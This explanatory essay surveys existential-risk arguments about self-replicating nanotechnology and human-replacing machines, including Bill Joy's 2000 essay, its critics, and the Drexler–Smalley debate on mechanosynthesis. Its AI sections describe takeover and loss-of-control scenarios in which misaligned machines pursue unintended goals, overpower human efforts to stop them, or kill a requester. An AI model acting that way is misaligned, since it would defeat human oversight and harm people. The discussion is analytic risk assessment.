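# Existential risk from self-replicating nanotechnology and from machines that can replace humans: the arguments and how they have been assessed

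## What the two claims are and what their terms mean

Since the 1980s, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over two ways in which a future technology might destroy humanity or end its control over its future. The first is through machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves using whatever matter is around them. If such machines escaped and nothing stopped them, they might multiply until they had consumed all life on Earth, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". The second is through machines that can do what people do, as well or better. These machines might overpower people or only make them unnecessary, and the worry is that in either case humans could lose control of events and perhaps their lives.

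The nanotechnology argument goes back to *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, presented both arguments together in a widely read magazine essay. Several of the words these arguments depend on have since changed meaning, and some of the disagreement comes from people using the same word for different things.

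### What counts as an existential risk

The usual starting point is *Existential Risks*, a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002). It sorts dangers by scope, from a single person to all of humankind, and by whether those affected could recover. An existential risk threatens all of humankind with an outcome from which it could not recover, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classes a conventional world war, a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years and threats to the planet's biodiversity as global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from them.

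Risk in this sense depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people who had to decide could not yet rule that out. A scenario can therefore count as an existential risk for years and stop counting as one once someone does the right calculation. This could happen to grey goo, and it would still have been correct to call it an existential risk before then.

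The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is ambiguous, because a civilisation of thinking machines that had replaced every human being might still qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, assume that the end of the species would also end humanity's prospects. They add that anyone who accepts successors as a continuation of humanity would have to revise the classification. A definition centred on people avoids this ambiguity by describing an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically curtailing what humanity could become.

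"The end of humanity" is often used to mean any of four different outcomes. One is mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even billions of deaths fall short of extinction, because people live scattered over the planet, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. Mass death without extinction is existential only if the survivors can never rebuild. An argument that humanity would go extinct, meaning that no living human remains, needs a further mechanism that would also reach the survivors.

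The nanotechnology claim involves the destruction of the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth. This would also cause human extinction, unless some people managed to survive without plants or animals. Humans could go extinct without the biosphere being destroyed, since something could kill only people.

Permanent loss of human control need not involve any deaths. People might remain numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to change their civilisation's direction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts a definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes "strict" loss of control, in which nobody can contain the harm and human extinction is the chief example, from "bounded" loss, which people could eventually reverse. Permanence makes a loss of control existential,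 but it is hard to establish, because failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

### What "nanotechnology" means

A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the scale of molecules. Drexler (2007), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a reissue of his 1986 book, uses "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" interchangeably for a new style of engineering with molecular parts. Governments and laboratories came to use the word far more broadly. The official American definition covers the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, which includes carbon nanotubes, strands of DNA folded into shapes, and microscopes that can move single atoms. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the United States' 2015 nanotechnology budget at more than $1.5 billion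 and found no focused effort towards Drexler's goal. Open Philanthropy's staff also knew of no argument that nanotechnology in this broader sense could cause a global catastrophe.

The arguments about catastrophe concern molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines and products by guiding individual molecules into place. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a solution and react when they happen to collide the right way. Molecular nanotechnology would rely on mechanosynthesis instead: a device holds a reactive molecule, carries it to a chosen spot and makes the bond there. Much of the theoretical work assumes products of diamondoid, here meaning stiff, strongly bonded, carbon-rich material. (Chemists use the word more narrowly.)

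Atomically precise manufacturing, a later and narrower version of the proposal, means using programmable factories to make large objects with atomic precision from common raw materials. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the evidence for this version is stronger than for the older one, and that it does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Several critics attacked the 1986 picture of tiny roaming builders, and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether their objections also apply to the factories.

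An assembler is a hypothetical roaming machine of molecular scale that builds other structures, possibly including copies of itself. In their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compare it with the ribosome, which follows genetic instructions to link amino acids into proteins in living cells. An assembler would also follow a sequence of instructions, but it would control the position and orientation of each new piece in three dimensions.

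A nanofactory is a fixed system of molecular tools, perhaps the size of a desktop machine, that needs supplied feedstock and power. Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, proposed that such a system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours. A nanofactory could also make the parts of another nanofactory, so in a sense it too can copy itself, but it could not operate in the wild. Freitas and Merkle note that replicating factories can remain inside a controlled environment and send out simpler, more rugged products.

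The grey goo catastrophe requires an autonomous replicator, a machine that copies itself using only materials and energy it finds in its surroundings. A rabbit is autonomous in this sense because it needs only grass, but a workshop that could make all its own tools would not be if it still needed deliveries of steel.

### Drexler's bottle and Drexler's goo

The most quoted numbers in the subject come from a passage in *Engines of Creation* about a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals, which Freitas and Merkle reprint at length. Drexler counted a million atoms for each of several robot arms and its box, about 100 million for a simple computer, and more for other parts, which came to less than 150 million. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. He assumed the replicator would handle a million atoms per second, because a fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules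 per second. At that speed, its replication time, the time it needs to make one copy of itself, would be 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Some bacteria replicate about as quickly under good conditions.

Each copy also builds copies, so a population that starts with one machine doubles every 1,000 seconds. After time t it reaches 2^(t/T), where T is the replication time. Ten hours (36,000 seconds) allow 36 doublings, which produce 2^36, or 68,719,476,736, machines, the "over 68 billion" in Drexler's text. If only the first machine built copies, it would make 36 in the same time.

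If the atoms average the mass of carbon, one replicator has a mass of about 2 × 10^-17 kilograms, and all 68 billion together have a mass of little more than a milligram. After thirty more doublings, which take a little over eight hours, the total mass passes a tonne. About 38 hours from the start, it would exceed the mass of the Earth. The result is very sensitive to T. With a replication time of 10,000 seconds instead of 1,000, ten hours would allow three complete doublings and produce eight machines.

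Drexler himself noted that none of this would happen in the bottle, because the chemicals would run out. His example shows what doubling does while supplies last, and its replicator gets its molecules ready-made. Freitas and Merkle describe a related design in which fuel and raw materials enter through pores from a surrounding liquid that someone has to provide. Drexler's example therefore leaves out how a machine would turn leaves or soil into usable parts, where it would get its energy, and how long it would take to spread to fresh material.

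Grey goo takes up two paragraphs and a note in a later chapter. Drexler imagined artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones with inedible foliage, and tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The masses of replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler chose the name to make a point about value, that something could outcompete all life and still be less interesting than a weed. In 2000, Robert Freitas made the first detailed calculation of how fast replicators could convert the world's biomass into more replicators, a process he gave the technical name global ecophagy. Drexler later regretted the phrase "grey goo" and played down the scenario.

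As an argument, the nanotechnology claim has four premises:

- N1. Engineers can build molecular machines of the required kind.
- N2. Such machines can copy themselves from natural materials, with energy they find for themselves.
- N3. They would outgrow living things and any defence people put up.
- N4. Someone would release them, on purpose or by mistake.

### The machine claim

The terms for advanced AI are newer and less settled. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes several kinds that people tend to lump together. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition the paper takes from Bostrom. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour loses its economic value. A superintelligence that couldn't do physical work, or that cost more to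 run than a human workforce, could leave most people in their jobs.

Human-replacing machines are a slightly wider class, made up of machines that can do the paid or political work for which people are now needed. Political work matters because rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers as well as on employees. These machines need not be superintelligent, and it might be enough for them to do the work adequately and cheaply.

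The machine claim starts from one premise and then forks:

- M1. Machines come to match or exceed people across most tasks.
- M2. Those machines pursue goals other than the ones their makers intended, and prevail over human efforts to stop them.
- M3. Machines displace people from the roles on which human influence rests.

The conclusion follows from M1 together with either M2 or M3. The first half of M2 describes misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. "Pursue" here does not imply an inner life. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a system that selects actions according to a badly specified objective can do great harm without being conscious or hostile. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

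M3 does not require machines to revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human work and thought, and that this reason weakens as machines take over. They use "disempowered" to describe people who can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The loss may be relative, with humans comfortable but holding a shrinking share of economic power, or absolute, with humans struggling to meet basic needs in a rich economy. "Gradual disempowerment" refers to the whole process, in which machines take over roles step by step.

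### Different premises, different evidence

Some of these premises are about physics, some about engineering and some about how people behave. N1 is partly physical, because a sound calculation or experiment could in principle settle for good whether the laws of chemistry allow such machines. Whether anyone can find a practical way to build them is an engineering question, and prototypes and the record of past attempts are evidence about it. N2 is mostly about engineering within physical limits, since a replicator can use only the elements and energy available in its surroundings. N3 involves all three, since energy and heat limit how fast replicators could grow, engineering determines what a defence could do, and people decide whether to build one in time. N4 is about who would want such a thing and how careful the others would be, which are questions about behaviour.

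In the machine argument, M1 is a premise about engineering, including cost. The first half of M2 is also about engineering, and researchers can study it by experimenting on existing systems. The second half, whether a misaligned machine would prevail, depends on physical resources and on what access people had given it. M3 depends mainly on what firms, voters and governments do when a machine is the cheaper choice. Evidence from history and economics is relevant to that question, but no laboratory result could decide it.

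The two arguments also differ in structure. Grey goo requires all four N premises to hold, while the machine claim requires M1 and at least one of M2 and M3. Suppose, for illustration, that each N premise has an even chance once the earlier ones are granted. Grey goo then has one chance in sixteen. If M1 has an even chance, and M2 and M3 each have an even chance if M1 holds, the machine claim has a chance between one in four and one in two, depending on how far M2 and M3 overlap. These figures are not estimates, and dividing either argument into more or fewer steps could lead to different guesses.

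The two claims partly overlap. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a vastly superior digital mind might rapidly perfect nanotechnological designs. If it did, N1 would no longer depend on what human engineers can do, and if the same mind also released what it designed, N4 would no longer be about human conduct.

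## Bill Joy's argument that self-replication makes these technologies different

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the technology magazine Wired, Joy (2000) treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem because each could produce things that copy themselves. Joy was then Sun's chief scientist. He had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. He returned to the subject after two conversations. In 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and in 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits whose parts were single molecules had become practical.

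Some early readers fixed on a passage about dependence on machines that Joy quotes from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. Without the autobiography, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots can copy themselves, so one accident or attack can grow into a far larger one.
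2. Making them will take knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups will be able to do it.
3. Companies are developing them in competition with one another, and nobody has a plan for where this leads.
4. Defences would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the things they guard against.
5. People should therefore give up the most dangerous lines of research, even if that means limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

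Joy called the last step "relinquishment" and supported it with a comparison to nuclear weapons. A bomb needed scarce material and secret information, at least at first, and its makers worked in government laboratories. The newer technologies have obvious commercial uses and depend on knowledge, which spreads more easily than uranium. Joy also took a warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he thought the chance to stop had passed very quickly. The project began out of fear that Hitler would get a bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. A plan for international control failed at the United Nations after 1946, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

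### Whether replication is the property that matters

"A bomb is blown up only once," Joy wrote, "but one bot can become many." The damage from ordinary weapons grows roughly in proportion to the number built, so large-scale destruction takes an industry. If someone releases n replicators, there are n × 2^k of them after k doublings, and the size of the first release hardly matters. A person who releases one is only ten doublings behind a government that releases a thousand, since 2^10 is 1,024. In Drexler's example, replication takes 1,000 seconds, so ten doublings take less than three hours. Defenders who destroyed 99.9 per cent of the replicators would also gain less than three hours.

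All this assumes that each machine leaves, on average, more than one working copy before it breaks down or something destroys it. If the average is below one, the population shrinks however fast the machines can work under ideal conditions, so the ability to replicate is not enough to cause a catastrophe.

Self-replication is not necessary for an extinction threat either, and Joy's own essay contains a counterexample. He thought that cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to 100 weapons would remove an extinction threat, which implies that thousands of bombs pose one even though they cannot copy themselves. Drexler later came to see weapons, rather than autonomous replicators, as the main danger from nanotechnology. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he argued that weapons made with advanced nanotechnology would be easier to build than such replicators and more likely to attract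 money. Nanofactories could make more nanofactories, so an arsenal might grow exponentially although no weapon in it could reproduce. Part of Joy's point about multiplication therefore still holds, but the multiplying would happen in somebody's factories, which makes it a problem more for arms control than for laboratory safety.

The danger Joy saw in robots depends even less on self-replication. The passages that first alarmed him, by Kaczynski and the roboticist Hans Moravec, are about humans depending on machines and competing with them. Both could happen with machines that people build in ordinary factories. Copying matters more for software, which Joy largely set aside because he thought replication in a computer network could at worst disable machines or bring down a service. That was reasonable in 2000, but programs now do skilled work, and anyone with the right files and enough chips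 can run a thousand copies of a capable one.

### Whether cheap knowledge means cheap capability

Joy wrote of the new technologies that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He had no example from nanotechnology, since nobody knew how to build an assembler. He made the claim more carefully about biological weapons, which he said take an enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate afterwards. If nanotechnology is similar, lone attackers become dangerous only after some large programme has done the difficult initial work and its results have spread. This makes the threat from small groups less immediate. It also strengthens the case for relinquishment, because only a few organisations would have to agree to stop in the early stage.

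Computer viruses are the best evidence for Joy's argument. Freitas and Merkle recount the journalist Clive Thompson's 2004 visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus-making program online. Thompson typed in a name, ticked a few options and got a three-kilobyte file that could wipe a hard drive. Skilled programmers often posted virus code online without spreading the viruses themselves, and teenagers who barely understood the code then spread them.

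But a virus writer can count on millions of computers ready to run the file, while plans for an assembler would be useless to anyone without a machine that could build it. The comparison with computer viruses would be much closer if nanofactories became common in homes, and the danger would then depend heavily on what their makers allowed them to produce.

AI fits Joy's description only in part. Building a leading system takes industrial-scale data centres, so the builders are few and well known. Copying a finished system costs far less, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

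### Brown and Duguid: what futurists leave out

Within weeks of the essay, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating all the later steps as trivial once someone has taken the first. In their view, simulations had shown that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had a detailed plan for building a working system, let alone one that was out of control.

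*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version, gives historical examples. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that reactors the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100. Protesters, regulators, accidents and worried neighbours had all hindered nuclear power. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable until consumers and farmers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn got into the food supply.

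These cases are good evidence against forecasts that ignore how people respond to a technology, but weaker evidence that people will prevent a catastrophe. Customers could refuse modified corn because companies had to sell it to them, but an army or a terrorist can use a technology without selling it to anyone. Public resistance held back civilian reactors but did not prevent the nuclear arms race.

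Brown and Duguid are more persuasive about replication itself, which they say always depends on an environment. Their example is an Australasian seaweed that escaped from aquariums and spread across the sea floor off France and California. It had found a suitable habitat with no predators, and its victims, mostly other seaweeds, could not organise against it. People can organise against a replicator. They have changed the conditions in which germs spread through sanitation, hygiene and the reporting of disease, and they can disconnect an infected computer. Brown and Duguid also quote Ralph Merkle, a proponent of molecular nanotechnology, who said that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled surroundings and that designing one as adaptable as a living thing would be far harder. In terms of the arithmetic above, society has to bring the average number of surviving copies below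 one before there are too many machines to deal with, but it does not have to destroy every replicator.

They are less fair about Joy's remedy, which they describe as scientists of good conscience refusing to do the work. Joy did want that, but he also asked for treaties and inspections, the kind of institutions they recommend. They accept that warnings can be "self-unfulfilling", as when Malthus predicted mass starvation and helped to prevent it by raising the alarm. On that view, Joy's essay is itself one of the social restraints on technology that he could not see. This makes their position hard to test, because a disaster that society averted looks the same afterwards as one that was never possible.

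Their confidence about the limits of machines now looks misplaced. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. They also cited a 2000 MIT conference where specialists rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. Machines that learn from examples now converse fluently and do professional work.

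### A gap in the case about robots

Another objection concerns Joy's logic. He reasons that computers will have human-level processing power by about 2030, that an intelligent robot will then be possible, and that from there it is "only a small step to a robot species". The step from processing power to an intelligent robot assumes that thinking is a kind of computation, so that enough processing power plus the right program would produce it. The idea of "downloading" people into machines, which Joy takes from Kurzweil and others, further assumes that a person is essentially software. Joy defends neither assumption, so his reasoning does not show that the future will be as dark as he feared, although it may be.

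In the 2000s, sceptics could also cite fifty years of failure to build a machine that talked like a bright toddler as evidence that minds are not computers. This argument has lost its force because people have since built machines that can match humans at many tasks, not because of anything in Joy's essay.

The objection also included a suggestion that engineers write a robot's ethical rules in formal logic. They might then prove in advance that it would never take a forbidden action, and the remaining danger would lie in what people chose to do with robots. This method suits machines that follow explicit rules, but today's leading systems acquire their behaviour through training, and nobody can yet give such a proof for them. The point about people still holds, but Joy had included deliberate abuse in his argument from the start.

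### Whether giving up research would work

Joy's model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by international conventions against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He saw that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. Inspectors can easily check a ban when the forbidden work looks different from legitimate work, as with nuclear tests, which release measurable radioactivity. In nanotechnology and robotics, there is no clear difference between the two. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need to be willing to report their colleagues.

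The Biological Weapons Convention is also a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggested. It has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

Freitas and Merkle think relinquishment would make the world more dangerous. They argue that attempts to block the research would fail, because no authority could stop every group forever, and would mainly slow down responsible groups, the ones most likely to develop defences. Nobody would then be able to respond to an attacker who ignored the ban. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalls that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and says that German missiles later fell on London as a result.

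The rocket story leaves out nearly seventy years and most of the reasons why Germany built missiles, so it is a poor proof. The general argument is stronger, but it also assumes that a defence would work and that nobody could develop it without also creating the threat. Joy denied that a defence would work, objecting that a nanotechnological shield might itself attack the biosphere.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Freitas and Merkle support an outright ban on the most dangerous systems and lighter regulation for the rest. In 2000 Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and replicate by themselves, but exempted computer simulations. This is a narrow form of relinquishment, and it would be easier to defend than Joy's because safe factories do not need the banned abilities. By late 2003 Joy was saying that the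 technologies would not stop themselves and that "the good guys" needed a head start.

Others rejected relinquishment for different reasons. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), Michael Dertouzos called it arrogant to suppose that human logic could anticipate the effects of research. That argument applies equally to anyone who promises that the research is safe. Dertouzos also doubted that faster chips would lead to smarter machines. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter. He too opposed relinquishment, but he shared Joy's worry about self-replicating technologies.

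### The essay a quarter of a century later

Joy put dates on several of his forecasts. He thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely" within 20 years, but it has not happened. He expected molecular electronics to mature and become enormously lucrative by 2010, but it is still a subject of laboratory research. His forecast about computing has been much more accurate. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, and thought they would need molecular circuits. Silicon chips have come close without them. A single AI chip now performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly a million times what a desktop computer managed in 2000, although the operations are less precise.

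James Pethokoukis, a writer who favours faster technological progress, criticises Joy's essay in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. He notes that Joy's nanomachines remain science fiction and that gene editing looks more promising than frightening, though 25 years without an engineered plague cannot show that a rare disaster is impossible. He accepts that AI has recently become powerful enough for a serious debate about whether the future will need people, at least as workers. He also suggests that the essay may have done harm by scaring the American government's nanotechnology programme away from Drexler's goals, but doubts about whether Drexler's machines could work are at least as good an explanation.

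Fears like Joy's were older than some readers supposed. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, traces the debate about self-reproducing machines back at least 150 years. Joy had heard the complaint that his worries were old, and he answered that knowing about a danger is no reason for failing to act on it. He claimed that the new development was that individuals would soon have such power within reach.

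Relinquishment has returned as a proposal about AI, with support from people who build it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. The personal refusal that Joy hoped for has also occurred. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. Coxon feared that companies are racing to build self-improving systems that nobody will be able to control. This fear is close to Joy's worry about competition without a plan, but it does not depend on machines that reproduce.

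## Whether machines that build with single molecules are possible

The physicists who once persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work doubted premise N1, that engineers can build molecular machines of the required kind. For decades both sides argued mainly from calculations and analogies, because nobody could make a series of chosen chemical bonds by mechanical positioning alone. In 2025 and 2026 a Canadian company reported doing this on silicon. Its results undermine one well-known objection to Drexler's proposal, but the structures it reported are tiny and most of the engineering has not begun.

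### What Nanosystems calculates

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Drexler meant *Nanosystems* (1992) to make a more conservative argument than *Engines of Creation*, namely that a limited range of manufacturing systems is feasible in principle. The central proposal of *Nanosystems* is a nanofactory that works without solvent. Devices tens to hundreds of nanometres across would carry reactive molecules along fixed paths to the places where bonds should form. Larger devices would join the resulting blocks into components, and so on up to objects people could handle.

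Drexler calculated that each device could perform more than a million operations a second, because the distances involved are so short. The tip of a metre-long robot arm, moving at ten centimetres a second, takes ten seconds to travel the arm's length. At the same speed, the tip of an arm 100 nanometres long takes a millionth of a second. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a device fed with parts one nanometre apart, moving at ten centimetres a second, could carry out about 100 million reactions a second.

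Making a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds would still take an enormous number of devices. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10^15 such devices. If each device contained a million atoms, all of them together would have a mass of only a tenth of a gram. Producing them is the harder problem, because only other devices of the same kind could make so many, and someone would have to make the first ones in a different way.

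A calculation like this can show that a finished machine would break no physical law. Drexler checked, for example, whether the parts would be stiff enough to stay in position despite constant jostling from heat. A design would also have to specify where the first machine's parts come from, the order in which they are assembled, and what happens when a step fails. Drexler has compared the debate over his work to discussions of spaceflight before Sputnik. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a correct equation relating a rocket's speed to its fuel, but it didn't cover how to build pumps or guidance systems, and the first satellite was launched 54 years later. Commercial fusion power stations would break no physical law either, but nobody has built one yet.

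Drexler expected mechanically guided reactions to be as reliable as switching in a computer. If a machine built parts of a million atoms each, placing one atom at a time, an average of one mistake per million placements would leave about 37 per cent of the parts perfect, while one per thousand would leave practically none. The error rate depends on the details of particular reactions, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Academies knew of no experiments from which to predict it.

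### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule. In a 2001 article for Scientific American, Smalley argued that the atoms around a reaction site all affect one another, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once, each with its own manipulator. The manipulators would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom bonded to a manipulator would often stay attached when the machine tried to put it down. He considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were impossible.

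Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied later that year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface and the other on a single tool, which does not have to control every atom nearby. They agreed that stickiness would spoil some reactions but saw no reason to think it would spoil all of them. Their main example was the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell. They argued that ribosomes could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles.

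The dispute continued in open letters and ended in December 2003 with an exchange in Chemical & Engineering News. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use without water. Drexler answered that his machines would not need enzymes, because guiding reactive molecules mechanically would prevent the unwanted encounters that cause side reactions. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together no more produces the intended chemistry than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He thought that most such reactions would give the wrong product.

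Neither man's argument could settle the question. The ribosome showed that Smalley's two reasons for calling a whole class of machines impossible did not apply to every molecular builder. But the ribosome uses reactions that evolved in water, so it is no evidence that equally dependable reactions exist for building diamond in a vacuum, and Drexler had no experiment to show that they do. Whether such machines could work depended on specific reactions with specific tools, which the exchange barely discussed.

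### Soft machines and hard ones

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a different criticism. In *Soft Machines* (2004) he asked why the molecular machines that already fill cells look so unlike Drexler's. At that size, water is effectively very thick, surfaces cling together, and moving molecules constantly batter everything. Proteins are floppy, and these conditions help them work. Their parts drift about until they meet and stick in the right arrangement, and a protein motor moves by changing shape when it binds its fuel. Drexler's gears and bearings would have to be stiff enough to resist the battering and would need an extremely clean environment. Jones also questioned whether small diamond parts would keep their shape, since atoms at a surface tend to rearrange, and how a sealed factory could take in raw materials without letting in contaminants.

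Jones's doubts matter most for the route to the first nanofactory. Drexler's preferred route begins with soft machinery. He described to Open Philanthropy a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules that would work in solution, with motors moving its head about a nanometre at a time. The head would uncover reactive sites on a surface, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. Engineers would use the printer's products to make better devices, and eventually a dry factory that works with hard materials. Jones doubted that soft machines could lead to such a factory. They rely on water to fold them into shape and on random motion to bring their parts together, so the skills gained in building them may be of little use for building machines that work in a vacuum.

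Drexler replies that engineers could move away from working in solution gradually. They could first add mechanical transport to a system in solution, then control where molecules go while leaving random motion to turn them the right way round, and use less solvent as this becomes convenient. He acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that he had not written extensively about this transition. He also said that the printer would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately. Making diamond one small piece at a time requires placing each piece to within a fraction of a nanometre, so there is a large gap between the printer and a machine that could do this.

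Jones's argument is stronger as a criticism of the route than as a proof of impossibility. Life depended on water and proteins from the start, so natural selection never acted on dry diamond machinery. Evolved machinery shows what works inside a cell, but a factory would not have to reproduce those conditions.

### Putting two carbon atoms on diamond

A more direct route is to try to build diamond with a microscope, without making soft machines first. The basic step is to place a dimer, here a pair of carbon atoms, at a chosen spot on a diamond surface. Merkle and Freitas proposed a family of tools for this, made of small cages of carbon atoms arranged as in diamond. In the germanium version, two germanium atoms hold the dimer, because carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon.

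A tool tip made of a few dozen atoms can't hold its load by friction, as a hand holds a brick, so it has to form chemical bonds with it. To release the dimer, the tool must let it bond to the surface and then pull away, and the dimer's bonds to the tool have to break before its bonds to the surface do. This is a version of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem that researchers can calculate.

A group that included Freitas and Merkle simulated the step in 2004. Breaking a strong chemical bond takes a few electronvolts. Lowering the loaded tool until the dimer touched the diamond released about 3 electronvolts, so it would happen readily. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the dimer behind required overcoming a barrier of roughly 5 electronvolts. Heat at room temperature provides only about a fortieth of an electronvolt at a time. A machine can supply the rest by pulling, but the same pull could also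 tear the dimer off the surface, which took less energy. The germanium tool failed to leave the dimer behind in four out of five simulated withdrawals, and a silicon version failed every time.

The simulation also showed a problem for a factory with many tools side by side. Two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, and a loaded tool could become useless by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbour. Keeping the tools apart would prevent this, but a calculation about one finished device may not show that this is necessary.

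*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, published in 2006, reports a later simulation with much better results. It moved the tool in small steps and recalculated the forces on the atoms each time. The germanium tool now placed its dimer successfully, both at 80 kelvin (about −193 °C) and at room temperature. The silicon tool worked only at 80 kelvin, and a tin tool deposited its dimer but became distorted. The germanium tool could also put down a second dimer and fit a third between the first two. To place a single dimer, it had to be within 0.05 nanometres of its target in one direction and 0.1 in the other. Simulating a surface of 200 atoms took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, according to *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a note on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

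The two results may be compatible, because which bond breaks first depends on how the pull spreads through the structure as well as on which outcome has the lower energy. Still, settling the question required an experiment, because a few simulated successes cannot establish an error rate of one in a million, and the methods involve approximations that matter when two outcomes differ by only about one electronvolt.

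### Why the diamond experiments stopped

Freitas and Merkle informally started the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000 to work out how to build a nanofactory. By 2010 it had 25 participants at 13 institutions, and its theorists had analysed 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, graphene and the tools needed to build them. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* describes nine such tools, including one that removes hydrogen atoms, one that adds them and one that places dimers. The collaboration considered these reactions only the first of four requirements for a nanofactory. The other three were ways to assemble finished parts, millions of production lines working in parallel, and software for designing the machinery.

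The only experimental group to join was led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had criticised Drexler's ideas in a long published debate with Chris Phoenix, a proponent, but thought the reactions were worth testing. The experiments received about $3 million and began in October 2008.

His group gave up on diamond after ten months. An experimenter must be able to see the surface atoms to know whether a dimer has landed in the right place, and apparently only one group in the world had managed this on the diamond surface in question. Years of work on the best shape for a diamond-building tool had not solved this problem. The group switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare in large, flat areas with few defects, and used a microscope tip to push tilted pairs of surface atoms back and forth between two positions. This controlled individual bonds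 mechanically but did not add any atoms.

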